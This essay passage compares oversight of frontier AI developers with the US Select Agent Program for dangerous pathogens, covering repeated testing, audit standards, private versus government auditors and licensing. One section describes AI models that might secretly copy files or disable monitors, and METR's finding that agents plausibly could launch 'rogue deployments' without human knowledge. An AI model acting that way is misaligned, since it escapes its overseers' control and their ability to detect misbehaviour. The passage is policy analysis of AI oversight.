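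Assessors can also repeat a test of a model many times, because testing does not use up the model in the way that checking treated anthrax for live spores uses up the sample. If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 runs of a scenario, 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Assessors can then change one detail at a time to learn what causes the behaviour. Repeated testing works only if the scenario resembles the conditions in which the model would do harm.

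### Fast changes, thin standards and no blood test

A registered entity needs approval before it adds a room, an agent or a line of work. A frontier AI developer can usually change a model or its safeguards without asking anyone, so an assessor may not know that an earlier conclusion no longer holds. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each audit state the assumptions behind its findings and that the findings lapse automatically when those assumptions fail. They propose combining periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, with reviews after major changes and continuous automated checks.

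Laboratory inspectors record faults against a detailed national manual and a regulation. AI assessors have few agreed standards, so a developer and an assessor can disagree about whether the same evidence shows a problem, as Anthropic and METR did over Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without common standards, it is also hard to compare fault counts between companies or calculate a detection rate.

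AI audits also have no equivalent of the blood tests that revealed infections in American laboratory workers when nobody had noticed an accident. No established test can show, by examining only the model, that it secretly copied a file or disabled a monitor last month. Outside victims may have evidence, as Hugging Face did, but misbehaviour within the developer's own network may leave none.

This gap matters because hidden misbehaviour is already plausible. METR concluded from its pilot that AI agents inside the four companies in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make these deployments highly robust against the companies' countermeasures, but it expected that to become more feasible within months.

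### Arguments over biosafety and other models

Proposals for AI to borrow from biosafety date back to at least 2019. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) described laboratory practices that AI researchers could learn from, including safety officers, training and graded safety levels. It also cautioned that another field's practices may not be widely used in that field, and may not do more good than harm.

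Anderson-Samways and Acharya concluded that the Select Agent Program has done good. They pointed to its ten suspensions and revocations among roughly 300 entities, and to three former CDC officials who considered registration effective. This is weak evidence, because the number of suspensions doesn't show how many dangerous laboratories the inspectors missed, and the officials had worked with the program as inspectors.

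The program's record on restricted experiments is more persuasive. Between 2014 and 2021, the CDC's half of the program received 113 requests for potentially restricted experiments. It judged that 20 met the definition and refused 8 of those. The program stopped some dangerous work before it began, which supports Anderson-Samways and Acharya's case for licensing AI development as well as the finished product. But the figures don't cover experiments that laboratories did not declare.

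Critics of the comparison can also argue that AI's dangers are too uncertain to list. Regulators know that Ebola is deadly and how to contain it, but experts may disagree about what a new model can do. Anderson-Samways and Acharya accept this point and recommend adding case-by-case risk assessments, as in Canada.

Such assessments may not be reliable either. In 2010 a National Research Council committee found that it would be many decades before anyone could predict a pathogen's danger from its genome well enough for regulation. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think a model's abilities could be similarly hard to predict. They suggest recording early warning signs from models that later proved dangerous, and slowing or pausing development where nobody can assess the risk.

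People also disagree about who should inspect AI developers. The Select Agent Program shows that government can recruit qualified inspectors, but AI companies pay much more than government. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because they doubt that governments can keep up with the technology.

Private auditing can fail too, as it did in the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard. The Boeing 737 MAX disasters also showed the danger of letting a company certify too much of its own work. Brundage and colleagues propose a body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, similar to the board that oversees American accounting firms. But this body would also need people who understand AI well enough to judge the auditors' work.

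Dario Amodei compared embedded assessors to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges objected that bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR has only the authority that Anthropic allows. Anthropic has since given up any veto over METR's reports, but METR still can't order the company to change anything. The comparison therefore describes METR's access more accurately than its authority.

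Strict oversight can also hinder useful research. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select agent researchers reported that the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% had spent research money on required security upgrades. A senior laboratory official told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that one researcher faced a year's wait for registration.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya reply that an AI licence should apply only to the riskiest models, and that the evidence on whether the pathogen rules stifled research is mixed. Requiring fewer licences would reduce the total burden but would not shorten the wait for each applicant. A year's wait would be especially harmful in a field where models change within weeks.

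Anderson-Samways and Acharya think AI rules as strict as those for pathogens may come only after a disaster, because Congress expanded the pathogen controls in response to the attacks of 2001. Brundage and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, where American law began requiring approval of new drugs only after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception. Some federal certification became mandatory in 1926 with the support of industry leaders, who thought commercial flying needed it to grow, but the standards rose sharply only after later crashes.
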